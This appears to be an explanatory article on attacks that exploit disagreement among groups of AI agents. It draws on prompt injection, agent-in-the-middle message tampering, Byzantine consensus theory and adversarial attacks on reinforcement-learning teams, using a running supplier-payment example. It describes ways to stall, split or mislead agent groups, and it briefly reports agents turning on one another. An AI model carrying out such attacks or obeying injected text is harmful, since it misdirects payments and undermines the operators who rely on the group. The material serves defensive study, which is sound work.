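# Exploiting disagreement between AI agents as an attack surface

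## Groups of AI agents and how disagreement can be used against them

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that exchange messages or share an environment while they work on a task. An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings, including the results of its earlier actions, and chooses what to do next. A large language model (a neural network that generates text) usually chooses the action, and software around the model turns its output into searches, file edits or payments. Teams of drones and robots with learned controllers are also multi-agent systems.

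Some groups of AI agents are built deliberately, so that the agents can divide the work and check each other's results. Others form when agents from separate projects have to work together. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a personnel agent that processes a new employee and has to deal with the IT department's agent over access and the finance department's agent over pay. In both kinds of group, the agents must at some point agree on a fact, an answer or who does what. An attacker can target that agreement instead of the individual agents.

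Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, describe an agent system formally as four things: a set of agents, a shared environment, a communication topology (who can send messages to whom) and a policy for coordinating them. At time t, agent i picks its action by applying a decision function to its own history, the record of what it has done and observed so far:

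action(i, t) = π_i(h_i,t)

The subscript on h indicates that each agent acts only on its own record, not the group's. Two copies of the same model can therefore act differently because they have read different things. Researchers use an agent's "beliefs" to mean roughly what its record leads it to treat as true.

### Five ways to join agents

Suppose a company uses three agents to approve payments to its suppliers. Each agent reads every bill, checks it against a different record, and votes to approve or refuse it. The orders agent looks up what the company ordered, the supplier agent looks up suppliers and their bank accounts, and the ledger agent looks up what the company has already paid. In the simplest version, the company pays a bill if at least two agents approve it. A bill for €48,000 comes in.

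The company could put an orchestrator in charge, an agent that plans the work, assigns it to the others and collects their results. It would ask each of the three for a check and then decide. *InconLens* (2026) counts this among the most widely used designs in practice. It helps that contradictory reports reach the same agent. Kim and colleagues ran 260 configurations on six benchmarks, with no attacker present, and found that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and the system only pooled their outputs, compared with 4.4-fold under central coordination. But the orchestrator is also a single point of failure, as Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out in *TAMAS*, a benchmark of attacks on agent groups.

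Agents that take turns in a fixed order don't need an orchestrator. For example, the orders agent writes down its finding, the supplier agent adds to it, and the ledger agent goes last. Some groups repeat the sequence in a loop. Others form a pipeline like the one in *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026), where a planner, a solver and a critic work before a "judger" that produces the final output. Later agents build on what earlier ones wrote, whether or not it is correct.

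With free hand-offs, the agent doing the work chooses which agent takes over. For example, a supplier agent that finds an unfamiliar account number on a bill can send it back to the orders agent instead of passing it on. This suits irregular work, but the arrangement itself doesn't stop agents from sending a disputed bill back and forth forever.

In a debate followed by a vote, all three agents answer, read the others' answers and answer again, for a set number of rounds. An aggregation rule, usually a majority vote, then turns their separate answers into one group outcome. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes a version in which a separate resolver reads the debate and decides the outcome.

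Peers can also share a workspace, which researchers call a blackboard. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) describes a system whose agents have no private memory module and communicate only through the board. A false entry is visible to every agent at once, so the survey *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025) warns that blackboards need protection against misinformation and malicious input. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, which documents an experimental feature of the company's coding agent, describes a mixed design in which a lead session assigns work, while its teammates pick tasks from a shared list and write to each other's mailboxes.

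Such mixtures are common. Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announced stable versions of five patterns in July, including fixed sequences, hand-offs, a shared group chat, and a manager with a team of specialists. Developers can switch between them without building anything new.

### What an attacker may want

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of security threats, lists subversion of consensus among the weaknesses that arise when agents collaborate. The phrase covers four rather different results.

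An attacker may want to prevent any decision. Each time two agents are ready to approve the €48,000 payment, the attacker raises a new doubt about the bank details with one of them, and the group starts again. The supplier goes unpaid, although no money is stolen. Groups can also stall without an attacker. Anthropic warns that agents in a team sometimes fail to mark a task as completed, which blocks every task that depends on it.

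An attacker may also try to make agents in a group take incompatible actions. For example, one agent releases the payment while another, which has read that the company cancelled the order, tells the supplier not to ship. Reid and colleagues use an invented power cut to illustrate how misunderstanding a single word can be enough. An agent that manages the grid reports a substation as "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail. The agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout.

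From outside, a group that agrees on a falsehood looks much healthier than one that disagrees. All three agents accept the false claim that the supplier has moved to a new bank, approve the bill within seconds, and send the money to the attacker's account. The group has reached consensus, but not valid consensus. Valid consensus requires all honest members to hold the same value, and the rules of the task must allow that value.

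Finally, an attacker may turn members of a group against each other. If the supplier agent correctly refuses the bill, the attacker could persuade the other two agents that it is faulty or hostile, so that they ignore its votes or cut off its access. Long-running agents built on Anthropic's Claude models have turned on one another.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists classify such failures as failures of safety or liveness, terms that Leslie Lamport introduced in 1977 for programs made of several simultaneous processes. Safety concerns what a program is allowed to do, and liveness concerns what it must eventually do (Lamport, 2024, *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*). For a group that has to agree, safety means never settling on a wrong or inconsistent outcome, and liveness means eventually settling. "Safety" here has none of its wider meanings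 in discussions of AI.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the exact version. It treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such runs. If a run finishes, its last state repeats forever.

- A property is a safety property if every run that violates it contains a point after which no continuation could put things right.
- A property is a liveness property if every unfinished run, however badly it has gone, still has some continuation that satisfies it.

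They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so the pair leaves nothing out.

"The group never pays into an account that does not belong to the supplier" is a safety property. Once such a payment goes through, the rule is permanently broken, and the log records when it happened. "The group eventually pays or refuses" is a liveness property. Even after three weeks of argument, the group could still satisfy it by deciding tomorrow, so a violation can't be proved from a log of any length. A group can be safe by never deciding anything, or live by approving every bill on sight, but it is difficult to be both.

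If the group must decide by a deadline, such as Friday, reaching a decision becomes a safety property, because midnight on Friday is an identifiable moment of failure. But a deadline needs a default outcome in case the group hasn't decided by then. An attacker who can stall the group can block any payment if the default is refusal, or force one through if the default is approval.

An attacker can turn members against each other to break either liveness or safety. Once two of the three agents stop voting, no bill can get two approvals, so the group loses liveness. It loses safety instead if it expels only the one member that had noticed the fraud.

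### Where the attacker stands

An attacker outside the group writes content that the agents will read, such as the bill itself or a page on the supplier's website. Plain lies may be enough, but prompt injection is a stronger tool. It is text placed in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. Kavathekar and colleagues call it direct when the attacker changes the user's request, and indirect when the text arrives through a tool, document or web page that the agent consults. For example, a bill that contains an order to approve it would be indirect injection.

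The weakness arises because developers put their own instructions and untrusted material into one prompt, and language models enforce no security boundary between the two, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. Programmers learned to contain SQL injection, an older attack on databases, by keeping commands and data apart. An official at the centre thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever contain prompt injection that way, according to TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*.

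An attacker on the channel sits between members and can read, alter, delay or drop what they send. Kavathekar and colleagues cite work by He and colleagues (2025) on this kind of attack, called "agent-in-the-middle". The attacker can make an honest agent look dishonest. If the supplier agent reports the same account number to both colleagues and the attacker changes one copy, the supplier agent appears to be equivocating, which means telling different members different things about the same matter.

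The attacker may also be an insider, a malicious agent that takes part as a legitimate member and acts only through its messages and votes. Researchers call a member Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including lying strategically. The term comes from the Byzantine generals problem, a puzzle about how generals can reach agreement when some of them are traitors. Kavathekar and colleagues use "Byzantine agent" more narrowly, for a member that disrupts the work with inconsistent or nonsensical output. They call members that coordinate towards a malicious goal "colluding agents", and members with similar functions that contradict each other on purpose "contradicting agents".

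These positions can overlap. An outsider whose injected text takes over the orders agent is effectively a member of the group, and the other two agents have no reason to distrust the orders agent's messages. Anthropic's coding agent guards against one version of this by telling the receiving agent when a message came from another session and not from the user. In one of its modes, an automatic check also treats an approval relayed by another agent as untrusted.

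### Why a group needs its dissenters

So far disagreement has looked like damage. It is also the main reason to have three agents approve a payment and not one, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose for the moment that any of the three could spot a fraudulent bill, that each misses it one time in ten, and that their mistakes are independent. With two approvals needed, the fraud succeeds only if at least two agents miss it:

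3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

That failure rate is under 3 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single agent. If two of the agents always copy the orders agent's conclusion, the votes become unanimous and the failure rate returns to 10 per cent.

An insider does more harm. If one member always approves, a single mistake by either of the others lets the fraud through, and the probability rises to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, almost twice that of one honest agent working alone. The company could improve safety by requiring all three approvals, which lowers the probability to 0.1² = 0.01 even with the insider present, but it would lose liveness because the insider could block every genuine bill.

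It is generous to assume that agents err independently, even without an attacker. Reid and colleagues accept that voting can correct individual errors, but describe two ways it fails. First, agents built on the same language model tend to share its blind spots, so their agreement adds little evidence. Second, agents tend to adopt the answer their peers seem to hold, which is known as conformity. If one agent confidently states an error and a second repeats it, each repetition adds to the pressure on the rest, even though no agent may have been sure of the claim at the start. Voting does not prevent this if the agents can see each other's votes.

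Designers therefore build disagreement into these systems. The blackboard system described above has a critic that points out errors and a "conflict-resolver" that looks for contradictions between messages. Anthropic suggests that users debugging software have several agents try to disprove each other's theories, arguing that a single investigator tends to settle on the first plausible explanation. The company says the surviving theory is much more likely to be the true cause, but it gives no measurements.

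An attacker can thus gain by causing disagreement or by preventing it, and a rule that protects against the first may make the second easier. Letting two agents overrule a third stops a single agent from blocking payments. But in the payment group, only the supplier agent can see the register of bank accounts. When the fraud consists of a changed account number, only that agent can detect it, and the other two can overrule its objection.

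### Correct agents, failing team

All these cases involve an agent that errs, lies or gives way. Imani and Lan (2026), in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, argue that a team can fail without one. They write about teams of drones and aircraft that must keep working when communications break down. No member of such a team has a complete picture. The team behaves coherently because commitments about who has which task, who keeps out of whose way and when each step happens keep its members' separate decisions compatible. If the members' beliefs diverge, each can still act correctly on its own information while their commitments no longer fit together. The team can then duplicate work, leave gaps in coverage, fly aircraft too close to each other or switch back and forth between decisions, with no clear point of fault.

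The payment group can fail in the same way. Suppose a clerk has already paid the €48,000 by hand. The ledger agent records this and tells the others, but an attacker on the channel delays its message by ten minutes. During the delay, the orders agent finds a genuine order, the supplier agent finds the right account, both approve, and the company pays twice. Neither agent misread anything, and testing either one alone would reveal no fault.

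Engineers usually expect decentralised teams to cope with this sort of thing, since such teams tolerate noise, lost messages and broken parts. Imani and Lan reply that the tolerance rests on an assumption about errors, namely that they are weakly related and tend to average out. An adversary's errors are neither. It can choose small distortions that look plausible to each agent and time them for the moments when coordination matters most, such as a change of plan or the transfer of a task. They follow the damage through four stages:

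- Distorted observations give agents different pictures of the world.
- Missing or late messages keep the pictures different.
- Near the threshold between two actions, a slight difference in belief produces a different choice.
- Agents that learn from the results then learn from misleading evidence, and the gap widens.

The tolerance that lets a team carry on despite small inconsistencies also keeps it from noticing them. Imani and Lan conclude that engineers should seek assurance about the team as well as the robustness of each agent. They would do this through "coordination invariants", conditions that must hold across all members throughout a mission. In Lamport's terms, these would be safety properties. Imani and Lan do not write any of them out.

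Imani and Lan published this four-page position paper in May 2026 in the proceedings of a symposium on military autonomy. It contains no experiments, simulations or formal model. Other work independently supports its starting point. Reid and colleagues had already argued that a collection of safe agents need not be a safe collection, and Kim and colleagues cite a 34 per cent overlap between agents' pictures of the world after ten interactions. Neither work includes an attacker, so both address whether beliefs drift, but not whether someone can steer the drift.

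The argument also depends less on the attacker being an AI than the "AI-against-AI" in the title suggests. A message delayed by ten minutes does the same harm whether a person or an AI delays it. Using AI to attack matters for a further claim, that an adversary could watch a team, probe its responses and adapt to each new defence. Imani and Lan did not run the experiments needed to show how small a disturbance would be enough, or whether a team would break down abruptly, as they expect, or gradually get worse.

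## What has been proved about agreement when some members are dishonest

Imani and Lan offer no formal model of how a team's members come to disagree. Computer scientists have had one for groups with dishonest members since Pease, Shostak and Lamport's *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980). In it, processors can communicate only by sending each other messages. The honest ones always report truthfully, and an unknown few may lie. Lamport later recalled that people had generally assumed three processors could cope if one was faulty. The paper proved that they can't. The result mattered to aircraft designers, but it spread slowly. A former Boeing employee told Lamport that the people who built the company's passenger planes knew of the problem because he had come across the work in 1986, but those who worked on its military aircraft still did not understand it in the early 1990s.

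### Three members and one liar

Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), retold the problem as the story of the Byzantine generals, who can communicate only by messenger. The problem becomes simpler if one general, the commander, sends an order to the others, the lieutenants. A solution must meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they obey the order that the commander sent.

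To make a joint decision, each member takes a turn as commander and reports what it has observed. Once all honest members have the same list of reports, they can apply the same aggregation rule and reach the same result.

Lamport and colleagues call messages "oral" if they always arrive unaltered, the receiver knows who sent them, and a missing message can be detected. With oral messages, a dishonest member can't interfere with what others send, but it can lie about what it heard.

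In the payment group, the supplier agent can play the commander. It has checked the account number on the €48,000 bill and reports "genuine" or "fake" to the orders agent and the ledger agent. Those two then tell each other what they heard. One of the three agents is an insider. The table shows two possibilities.

| Message | If the ledger agent lies | If the supplier agent lies |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier agent to orders agent | "genuine" | "genuine" |
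| Supplier agent to ledger agent | "genuine" | "fake" |
| Ledger agent to orders agent | "I heard 'fake'" | "I heard 'fake'" |

The orders agent sees only the top and bottom rows, which are the same in both cases. If the ledger agent is the liar, the supplier agent is honest, so the second condition requires the orders agent to accept "genuine". Since the orders agent can't tell the two cases apart, it must also accept "genuine" when the supplier agent is the liar.

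The ledger agent has the same difficulty. When the supplier agent lies, it tells the ledger agent "fake", while the orders agent reports hearing "genuine". The ledger agent would receive the same messages if an honest supplier agent had reported "fake" to both and the orders agent were lying, so it must accept "fake". The two honest agents now hold opposite answers, which breaks the first condition. Further rounds of messages don't help if the liar keeps its story consistent.

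Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. They refer readers to the 1980 paper for the rigorous version.

A group can avoid the problem by sending all its votes to one trusted program, so that there is only one count. However, that program is a single point of failure, as an orchestrator is. The impossibility result applies to groups whose members must each work out the outcome for themselves, such as a team of drones without a base station.

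### How many members a group needs

With oral messages, a group of n members can withstand f dishonest ones only if

n ≥ 3f + 1

Withstanding one liar therefore requires at least four members, withstanding two requires seven, and withstanding three requires ten. The proof builds on the result that three members cannot withstand one liar. If a protocol let six members withstand two liars, three members could run it by playing two parts each. A single liar among the three would control only two of the six parts, which the protocol can withstand. This contradicts the three-member result, so no such protocol exists.

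Requiring only rough agreement doesn't reduce the number of generals needed. Lamport and colleagues showed that the same bound holds if the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of each other.

With four members, the honest ones can reach agreement even if one member lies. Suppose the company adds an audit agent. The supplier agent reports to the other three, each of them tells the other two what it heard, and each accepts the majority of its three reports. If the supplier agent honestly reports "genuine" and the ledger agent lies about it, the orders agent and the audit agent each have two reports of "genuine" and one of "fake", so they accept the right answer. If the supplier agent is the liar, the other three pass on its reports accurately. All three then have the same three reports and reach the same answer, whatever the supplier agent told each of them, but that answer may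 be false.

The general version of this protocol requires many messages. In the smallest group in which it works, distributing a single report takes 9 messages if there may be one liar, 156 if there may be two, and 3,609 if there may be three. The group has to repeat this for every member's report.

Practical systems often rely on a different calculation that gives the same bound. It uses quorums, which are sets of members large enough to decide for everyone. If one of four members may be dishonest, the group can't wait for all four to reply, because the dishonest one may never do so. Three replies must be enough. Any two sets of three members drawn from four share at least

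3 + 3 − 4 = 2

members. At most one of these is dishonest, so at least one honest member belongs to both sets. It will not confirm both "pay" and "refuse" for the same bill, so the two answers can't each collect three confirmations.

A group of three with one possible liar would have to act on two replies, because the liar might not answer. Two pairs may share only one member, and that member may be the liar, who can confirm "pay" to one colleague and "refuse" to the other. In general, if up to f of n members may be dishonest, two quorums of n − f members share at least n − 2f. That overlap is certain to include an honest member only if n is more than 3f. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Castro and Liskov (1999) presented a protocol for tolerating dishonest members that was fast enough for real services. Earlier protocols were too slow or relied on known limits to message delays.

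### What signatures change

The bound is so high because a liar can misreport what another member said. Signed messages prevent this. Lamport and colleagues assume that nobody can forge an honest member's signature or alter a signed message unnoticed, and that anyone can check a signature.

If reports are signed, three members are enough to cope with one dishonest member. Suppose the supplier agent again equivocates, sending a signed "genuine" to the orders agent and a signed "fake" to the ledger agent. When those two exchange the signed originals, both hold contradictory reports that only the supplier agent could have signed, so both know that it is dishonest. They can then follow a rule fixed in advance, such as refusing the bill. If the ledger agent is the liar instead, it can't forge the supplier agent's signature on a "fake" report.

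Signatures let honest members obtain identical reports however many liars there are. But a majority vote on those reports still needs an honest majority, because liars who outnumber the honest members can win the vote without telling different members different things. This is consistent with Lamport's note, which requires 2f + 1 members to tolerate f liars.

Signatures also limit what an attacker on the channel can do. A link that corrupts oral messages does as much harm as another faulty member, but when messages are signed, the attacker can only cut the link. Anyone can still replay a signed message they have seen, so Lamport and colleagues number the messages. This would stop an insider from presenting a message that said "genuine" last month as if it were today's.

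A signature shows who sent a message, but not whether the sender is still trustworthy. If injected text has taken over the supplier agent, its false reports still carry a valid signature.

### Why a group may never decide

All these protocols need members to notice when a message is missing. In practice, a member waits for a fixed time and then treats the message as missing. This works only if delays have a known limit and the members' clocks roughly agree.

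Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, studied agreement without timing assumptions. Messages can take arbitrarily long, so a member that has stopped looks the same as a slow one. They proved that even if nobody lies, every message arrives intact, and at most one member stops working, no protocol whose members follow fixed rules can both keep its decisions consistent and guarantee that it reaches a decision.

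A group's state is open if the group could still decide either way. The proof first shows that some starting state is open. If the members' initial votes always determined the outcome, changing one vote at a time could turn a start that leads to "pay" into one that leads to "refuse". At some point, changing a single member's vote would flip the outcome. But that member might have stopped before sending anything, and the group must be able to decide without it. The other members would then see no difference between the two starts and would reach the same decision in both, which is a contradiction.

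The proof then shows that a group that could still reach either outcome can remain undecided. For any waiting message, some order of events delivers it and leaves both outcomes possible. Otherwise, the outcome would at some point depend on one member's next step, and the group could not safely finish if that member went silent. Always delivering the oldest waiting message in such an order produces an endless run in which every message arrives, every member keeps working and nobody decides. This can happen even though no member has stopped, because the group must allow for that possibility and so cannot require an answer from any particular member.

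An attacker who wants to stall the group therefore does not need to lie. Controlling the order in which messages arrive could be enough. Fischer and colleagues also conclude that every asynchronous protocol for committing a database transaction has a "window of vulnerability", during which delaying one process can hold up all the others. This gives some formal support to Imani and Lan's claim that an adversary gains by timing its disturbances. However, the theorem shows only that a harmful order exists, not that an attacker could find it while the group is running or maintain it for long.

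Fischer and colleagues thought the problem might still be solvable in practice. They suggested making more realistic assumptions about timing, or requiring only that the group decide with probability 1, which protocols can achieve by making some choices at random.

Deadlines help too, but an attacker can exploit them. If an attacker delays an honest member's message past the deadline, that member appears to have failed and counts toward the f faults the group can tolerate. Castro and Liskov's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* describes a protocol that remains safe in networks without timing guarantees, such as the Internet. By the 1985 theorem, it can't also guarantee liveness there. An attacker who slows the network enough may stop the group from reaching decisions, but can't make its honest members reach conflicting ones.

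### Averaging without trusting the extremes

Some groups don't have to choose between two answers. Drones that need a common altitude can gradually move towards each other's values, and each may be able to hear only its neighbours. With plain averaging, one member that never changes its value can eventually pull all the others to it. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a filtering rule called W-MSR that limits this influence. The designer chooses F, the number of dishonest neighbours that each member should be able to withstand. In every round, each member does the following:

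1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Of the values above its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the lowest of the values below its own.
3. It moves to a weighted average of its own value and those that remain.

Suppose an agent estimates that a delivery will take 10 days, and four neighbours report 9, 11, 12 and 40. With equal weights, the plain mean is

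(10 + 9 + 11 + 12 + 40) / 5 = 16.4

which is higher than every estimate except the 40. With F = 1, the agent discards 9 and 40 and gets

(10 + 11 + 12) / 3 = 11

The neighbour that reported 9 may have been honest, but the agent can't know which extreme value is the lie. If that neighbour had reported 13 instead, the agent would have discarded only the 40, because no value would have been below its own.

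A false value above or below every honest one is always among the F highest or F lowest, so the rule removes it. Honest members therefore never leave the range in which they started, but an attacker still has considerable influence within that range. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated 14 members, one of them dishonest. Under plain averaging, the dishonest member drove the others out of their original range. Under W-MSR it could not, but it could still steer them to any value within the range by adopting that value and never changing it.

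Whether the honest members converge depends on which members can hear which others. LeBlanc and colleagues call a network r-robust if, for any two separate groups of members, at least one group contains a member with at least r neighbours outside that group. If each honest member has at most F Byzantine neighbours, W-MSR guarantees convergence exactly when the network of honest members is (F + 1)-robust. A designer can't check this condition without knowing who will be honest, but making the whole network (2F + 1)-robust is sufficient. If every member can hear every other, the exact condition reduces to n ≥ 3F + 1, the same bound as before.

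Without enough links between camps, the filter can itself cause a split. In one example, eight honest members form two camps of four, and each member hears everyone in its own camp and two members of the other. One camp starts at 10, the other at 20, and F = 2. In every round, each member discards the two values from the other camp as extreme, so neither camp ever changes its value. This network is still well connected by the usual measure, since an attacker would have to remove five of the eight members to disconnect it.

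LeBlanc and colleagues had no efficient way to check whether an existing network is robust enough, because the definition of robustness covers every possible pair of non-overlapping groups of members. Building a robust network is easier, because a designer can start with a small r-robust network and have each new member listen to at least r existing members.

### Where language-model agents break the assumptions

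These theorems' guarantees hold only if honest members follow the protocol exactly, but a language model that receives the protocol as written instructions may miscount votes or skip a step. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer found in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) that honest agents often fail to agree even without an attacker, mostly because they run out of time.

Developers can avoid some of these errors by having ordinary software exchange and count the messages, so the model supplies only an answer. But honest members may still give different answers. Lamport and colleagues point out that majority voting relies on honest processors producing the same output from the same input. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies that read the same bill can reach different conclusions.

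Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, treat honest agents that give wrong answers as Byzantine too, so mistakes and attacks count toward the same fault limit. One of their test groups has seven agents, including one attacker and two weaker models that are honest but unreliable. The classical bound would require ten members to tolerate these three potential faults, but Lee and colleagues can use fewer because they prove a weaker guarantee.

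#### A known limit on faults

The designer must also know the maximum number of members that could be faulty. This is difficult if outsiders can join the group, because one attacker can pose as several participants, known as Sybil identities. It is also difficult if all the agents read the same documents, because a single injected instruction could make all n members dishonest at once.

The theorems do not require faults to be independent, since they hold for any f faulty members, even if these work together. Independence matters when the designer estimates f. Suppose each member fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, a group of four exceeds its limit of one failure about 5 per cent of the time, and a group of ten exceeds its limit of three about 1 per cent of the time. If all members fail together, as when the payment agents copied each other, both groups exceed their limits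 10 per cent of the time.

Castro and Liskov acknowledge that their protocol can't mask a software error present in every copy. One remedy is for separate teams to write different versions of the software. But developers tend to make similar mistakes, according to *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a blog review of the paper with the same title.

Copies of one language model vary even less. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports that when 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the shared code) with the same name. In a writing workshop, several agents gave their first story the same title, although nobody had suggested a subject.

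A group of 30 can withstand nine Byzantine members. A misleading document that fooled as many agents as chose that branch name would fool twice that number. But no branch name is wrong, so the experiment shows that the agents make similar choices and doesn't measure how often they make the same mistake. A more relevant observation came when Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive. Over half the agents chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could communicate. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different companies' models.

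Similar behaviour can also stall a group without any false messages. In another experiment, agents shared a system with limited capacity for running jobs. Each tried to get its own work through by checking the queue many times a second, and together they flooded it. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

#### Values that members can compare

Majority voting works only if answers match, and W-MSR works only if answers can be sorted and meaningfully averaged. Many of the things that language-model agents must agree on meet neither condition. For example, the average of two bank account numbers lies between them, as W-MSR guarantees, but it may match another person's account or none.

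Free text is harder still, because agents may express the same finding in different words or read the same words differently. Lamport and colleagues describe a similar problem in hardware. Connecting every processor to the same wire may not prevent equivocation, because a faulty device could send a signal so weak that some processors read it as 0 and others as 1. An ambiguous entry on a shared blackboard, like the word "stable" in Reid and colleagues' power cut, can have the same effect.

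In Lee and colleagues' method, the receiving agent scores each reply from 0 to 1 so that replies can be compared. It then discards up to F of the lowest-scoring replies, provided they score below its own answer. They prove that any reply it keeps scores at least as high as the worst-scoring reply from a reliable agent. Because this guarantee is only about the receiver's scores, it does not rule out keeping a persuasive lie that scores well.

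#### Agreement and truth

Even if all the other assumptions hold, the theorems guarantee only that honest members agree, not that they are right. Lamport and colleagues note that if an input device supplies a meaningless value, their protocols only ensure that every processor uses the same meaningless value. They also say that a few traitors can swing a majority only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case "neither decision could be called bad". That may be reasonable when generals differ over tactics, but if honest agents are split over a fraudulent bill, one of the two decisions is certainly bad, and a single insider can bring it about.

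Groups with no dishonest members can also agree on the wrong answer. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, while facts known only to individual agents showed that the other was better. Groups built on most of the company's models chose correctly only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, though a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups built on its Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time.

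The distinction matters for claims that language-model agents can exceed the classical bound. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that groups of seven did well with six malicious members. But they measured how many answers were correct, using ten questions per task. In their pilot experiment on school mathematics, between 63 and 71 per cent of the agents' first answers were already right. The one honest agent could account for only 14 percentage points of that, so most of the supposedly malicious agents' answers must have been correct. In any case, the result doesn't contradict the theorem. As Lamport and colleagues note, the generals' problem is vacuous with so many traitors, because a single honest member has nobody honest to disagree with.

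## Attacks on simulated teams and robot swarms trained by reinforcement learning

The protocols in the previous section specify what each member should do when a partner's message is missing or contradictory. Teams of drones or robots with learned controllers may have no such rules. Their members learn to coordinate by training together, and they can cope with an unreliable partner only if they happened to learn how during that training.

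### How a team comes to rely on its members

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn together and all receive the same reward. If r_t is the team's reward at step t, they try to maximise the expected value of

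r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Most of the teams in this section were trained centrally but act separately. During training, the algorithm has access to the whole situation and works out how much each agent contributed to the shared reward. Afterwards, each agent observes only its own surroundings and has to anticipate what its partners will do, based on training in which those partners were competent and nobody tampered with their observations.

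Suppose two robots earn a reward only if they leave a building by the same door, and a light shows both of them which door to use. If an attacker makes both robots see the light over the wrong door, they still leave together and earn the reward. If the attacker deceives only one, they leave by different doors and earn nothing, although the other robot made no mistake. The other robot could have waited to see where its partner went, but its training gave it no reason to.

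Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) write in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that when coordination partly fails, agents face situations they rarely met in training, and the team's performance can collapse abruptly.

### False observations for one agent

In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) published what they believed was the first study of attacks on cooperative teams trained by reinforcement learning. They used a benchmark based on the video game StarCraft II, in which five trained agents, each controlling one soldier, fought five opponents. The attacker could alter only one agent's observations. It first learned which actions by that agent would hurt the team most, then altered the observations so that the agent's own policy would choose those actions.

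The team's win rate fell from 98.9 per cent to zero, and its average reward fell from 20 to 9.4. The deceived agent behaved much like one the attacker controlled directly, which left its team at the start and hid until the battle was almost lost. Sometimes it also lured teammates away.

The zero is less striking given another of their results, that the team won only 3.4 per cent of its battles when the victim simply acted at random. The battles were five against five, so the team had no soldiers to spare, and losing one agent's contribution was almost enough to make it lose every time. The experiment strongly suggests that a trained team can depend on each of its members, but it provides little evidence that the attack confused the other four.

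The attacker also needed a lot of access, including the parameters of the victim's model. Lin and colleagues describe the alterations as minor. On average, the changes added up to 8.3 across 96 numbers that each range from −1 to 1, equivalent to moving about four of the numbers from one end of the range to the other.

All this was done on one map, with teams trained by one method, QMIX. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the same map, training method and kind of victim, and cut the team's reward further. The result doesn't show whether teams trained by newer methods are equally vulnerable.

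### A member that misleads the others

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, gave the attacker control of one agent on the team. The attacker can change what the other agents observe only by moving that agent where they can see it. The term "minority influence" comes from social psychology, where it means that a few people sway a majority.

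The attacker trains in a simulator against a team with fixed policies. It learns to predict how each victim will respond to its moves, while a separate learning program identifies the responses that would most harm the team as a whole. The attacker earns extra reward for steering victims towards those responses.

Li and colleagues tried rewarding the attacker for its influence on the victims, measured by mutual information, a statistic for how much two agents' actions reveal about each other. The attack was often weaker with this reward than without it. Mutual information is symmetrical, so the attacker could raise it by following the victims, which was easier than changing their behaviour. The final version of the reward counts only the attacker's influence on the victims.

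The attack did more harm than four rival methods in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. In a battle of ten soldiers against eleven, the victims split into two groups that reached the enemy at different times. They also spread their fire over several opponents, although they had been trained to destroy one at a time. This is closer to induced disagreement than the 2020 result, because the victims kept fighting but no longer fought together.

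Li and colleagues then tried the attack on ten small physical robots that had learned in simulation to gather in one place. Over ten runs of each method, their attack beat the best rival by an average of 5.43 points, a statistically significant difference. However, the score measured the distances between all the robots, so an attacker could raise it just by driving away. The robots' behavior is more informative. The honest robots gathered as usual under the rival attacks, but under the new attack one of them joined the attacker while most of the others still met.

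That is a modest success, but the attacker used a policy learned entirely in simulation, without further training on the physical robots. It didn't need the victims' parameters, though during training it did need their policies to practise against and a simulator that revealed the full state of the game.

### Making agents see different worlds

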